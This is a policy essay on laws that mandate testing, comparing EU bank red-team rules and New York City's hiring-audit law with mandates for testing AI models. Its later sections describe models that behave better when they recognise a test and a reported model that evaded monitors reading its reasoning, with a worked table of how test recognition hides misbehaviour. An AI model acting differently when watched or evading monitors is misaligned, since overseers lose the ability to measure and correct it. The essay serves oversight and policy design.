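Even this detailed regulation was late, taking effect in July 2025, nearly six months after the duty began. The delay did little harm because banks and supervisors had been using TIBER-EU for years. A gap between a duty and its technical rules is therefore tolerable when people already agree on how to do the work, but AI developers and officials had no such agreement in 2023.

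The analogy is weaker in three respects:

- **Success is easier to recognise.** A red team either reaches the payment system or doesn't.
- **Banks change more slowly.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 12 weeks apart, so a bank-style attack on the older model would still have been under way when the newer one came out.
- **Waiting has a cost.** More than ten years passed between the first British exercises and the EU duty. At that pace, counting from the language model exercises of 2022, a duty to test AI models would arrive in about 2033.

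### New York City fixed the measure and left the scope open

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls it the most developed audit mandate among its examples from American and European law, and notes that the meaning of an AI "audit" is often still vague.

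The law specifies exactly what the auditor calculates. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

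The law's scope is even looser. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, for example when an employer gives a tool's score more weight than any other criterion. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, since some may have had no tool of the kind it covers and others may have concluded that theirs was exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits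 in 44 reports, in a search that ran until November 2024. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

#### Why so few bad results appeared

The published audits in *Null Compliance* contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. *Null Compliance* also reports that people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime.

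Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer, because publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. New York's experience makes it more plausible that reporting duties like the one in the 2023 executive order discourage testing, especially when a law also requires companies to publish the results.

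Missing data can also hide a bad result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. If they were all women, the true rate for women was 42 out of 140, or 30%, and the ratio was 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that when they allowed for missing data, acceptable published ratios could often fall below 0.8.

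City officials did little to correct this. The state comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

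New York's law supports both claims to some extent. It created a market for auditors, which might otherwise have taken longer to develop. But its precise requirements also encouraged auditors to calculate one ratio, which Gerchick and colleagues consider an incomplete test of bias. Most employers were able to avoid scrutiny because another part of the law was vague.

AI developers couldn't escape a testing law as easily as the New York employers could, because there are few of them, they build their own models, and the main laws use computing power or revenue to decide who is covered. The New York audits also differ from red-teaming in that they measure how a tool treats ordinary applicants, with no attacker involved. The employers' reluctance to publish bad results is a more relevant comparison, because AI companies also have lawyers who may advise against publishing.

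### The case for leaving the method open

The Chinese and New York rules shaped testing more than the vague American texts did, and not always for the better. This supports the usual defence of vague mandates, which is that a test fixed in detail by law can go out of date, and companies can learn to pass it without becoming safer. The law may also name the wrong measure, and people will produce that measure anyway.

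Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. A tester can replace questions that have leaked into a model's training data. But if a model behaves better whenever a question looks artificial, new questions don't help unless they look more realistic.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra report more signs that the model knew it was being tested, which suggests that this awareness is becoming more common.

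A fixed pass mark could be undermined if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it takes to be real and 0.5% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.5% × *r* + 10% × (1 − *r*).

| Share of test cases the model recognises | Measured rate of misbehaviour | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
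| 20% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.45% | 10% |

A law with a 5% limit would fail the model when it recognised half the cases as tests and pass it when it recognised 90%, even though its behaviour in real use hadn't changed. China's monthly updates would keep the questions fresh, but 1,000 short questions on forbidden subjects would still look like a test.

Vague wording doesn't solve this problem either, because a company that chooses its own method can run an equally artificial test. The company's only advantage is the freedom to try something more realistic when the old test stops working, and a vague law gives it little reason to do so if the old results look good.

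### What a law can fix without fixing the attack

Critics of vague mandates can ask for more specific rules without asking for a fixed list of attacks. The European bank rules don't prescribe attack techniques, but they specify who may carry out the attack, how long it must last, which systems the testers can reach and what the bank must do with the findings. Testers can therefore switch to a new technique without waiting for legislators. The EU's code of practice for AI takes a similar but looser approach.

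New York's experience suggests that an official rule should define which companies are covered, and that a company claiming an exemption should have to explain why. Gerchick and colleagues recommend standard formats and a central public archive. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. California, New York State and Illinois could avoid these problems by keeping every version of a developer's framework and test reports in one place.

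Rules about effort and access also have weaknesses. A company could meet a 12-week minimum with unskilled testers, which is why the bank rules also set qualifications. More disclosure can give a company a stronger reason to avoid bad results, as it apparently did in New York. The most sensitive findings might therefore have to go to a regulator first, with a public summary later.

Reporting rules could at least expose some of the error from test recognition. Testers who can read a model's written reasoning can look for signs that it suspected a test, and a law could require companies to report those cases separately, whatever the attack. In the example above, the rate is 10% among cases the model didn't recognise as tests, although the overall rate is only 1.45%. This method works only while models reveal their suspicions in their reasoning, and in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was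 also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
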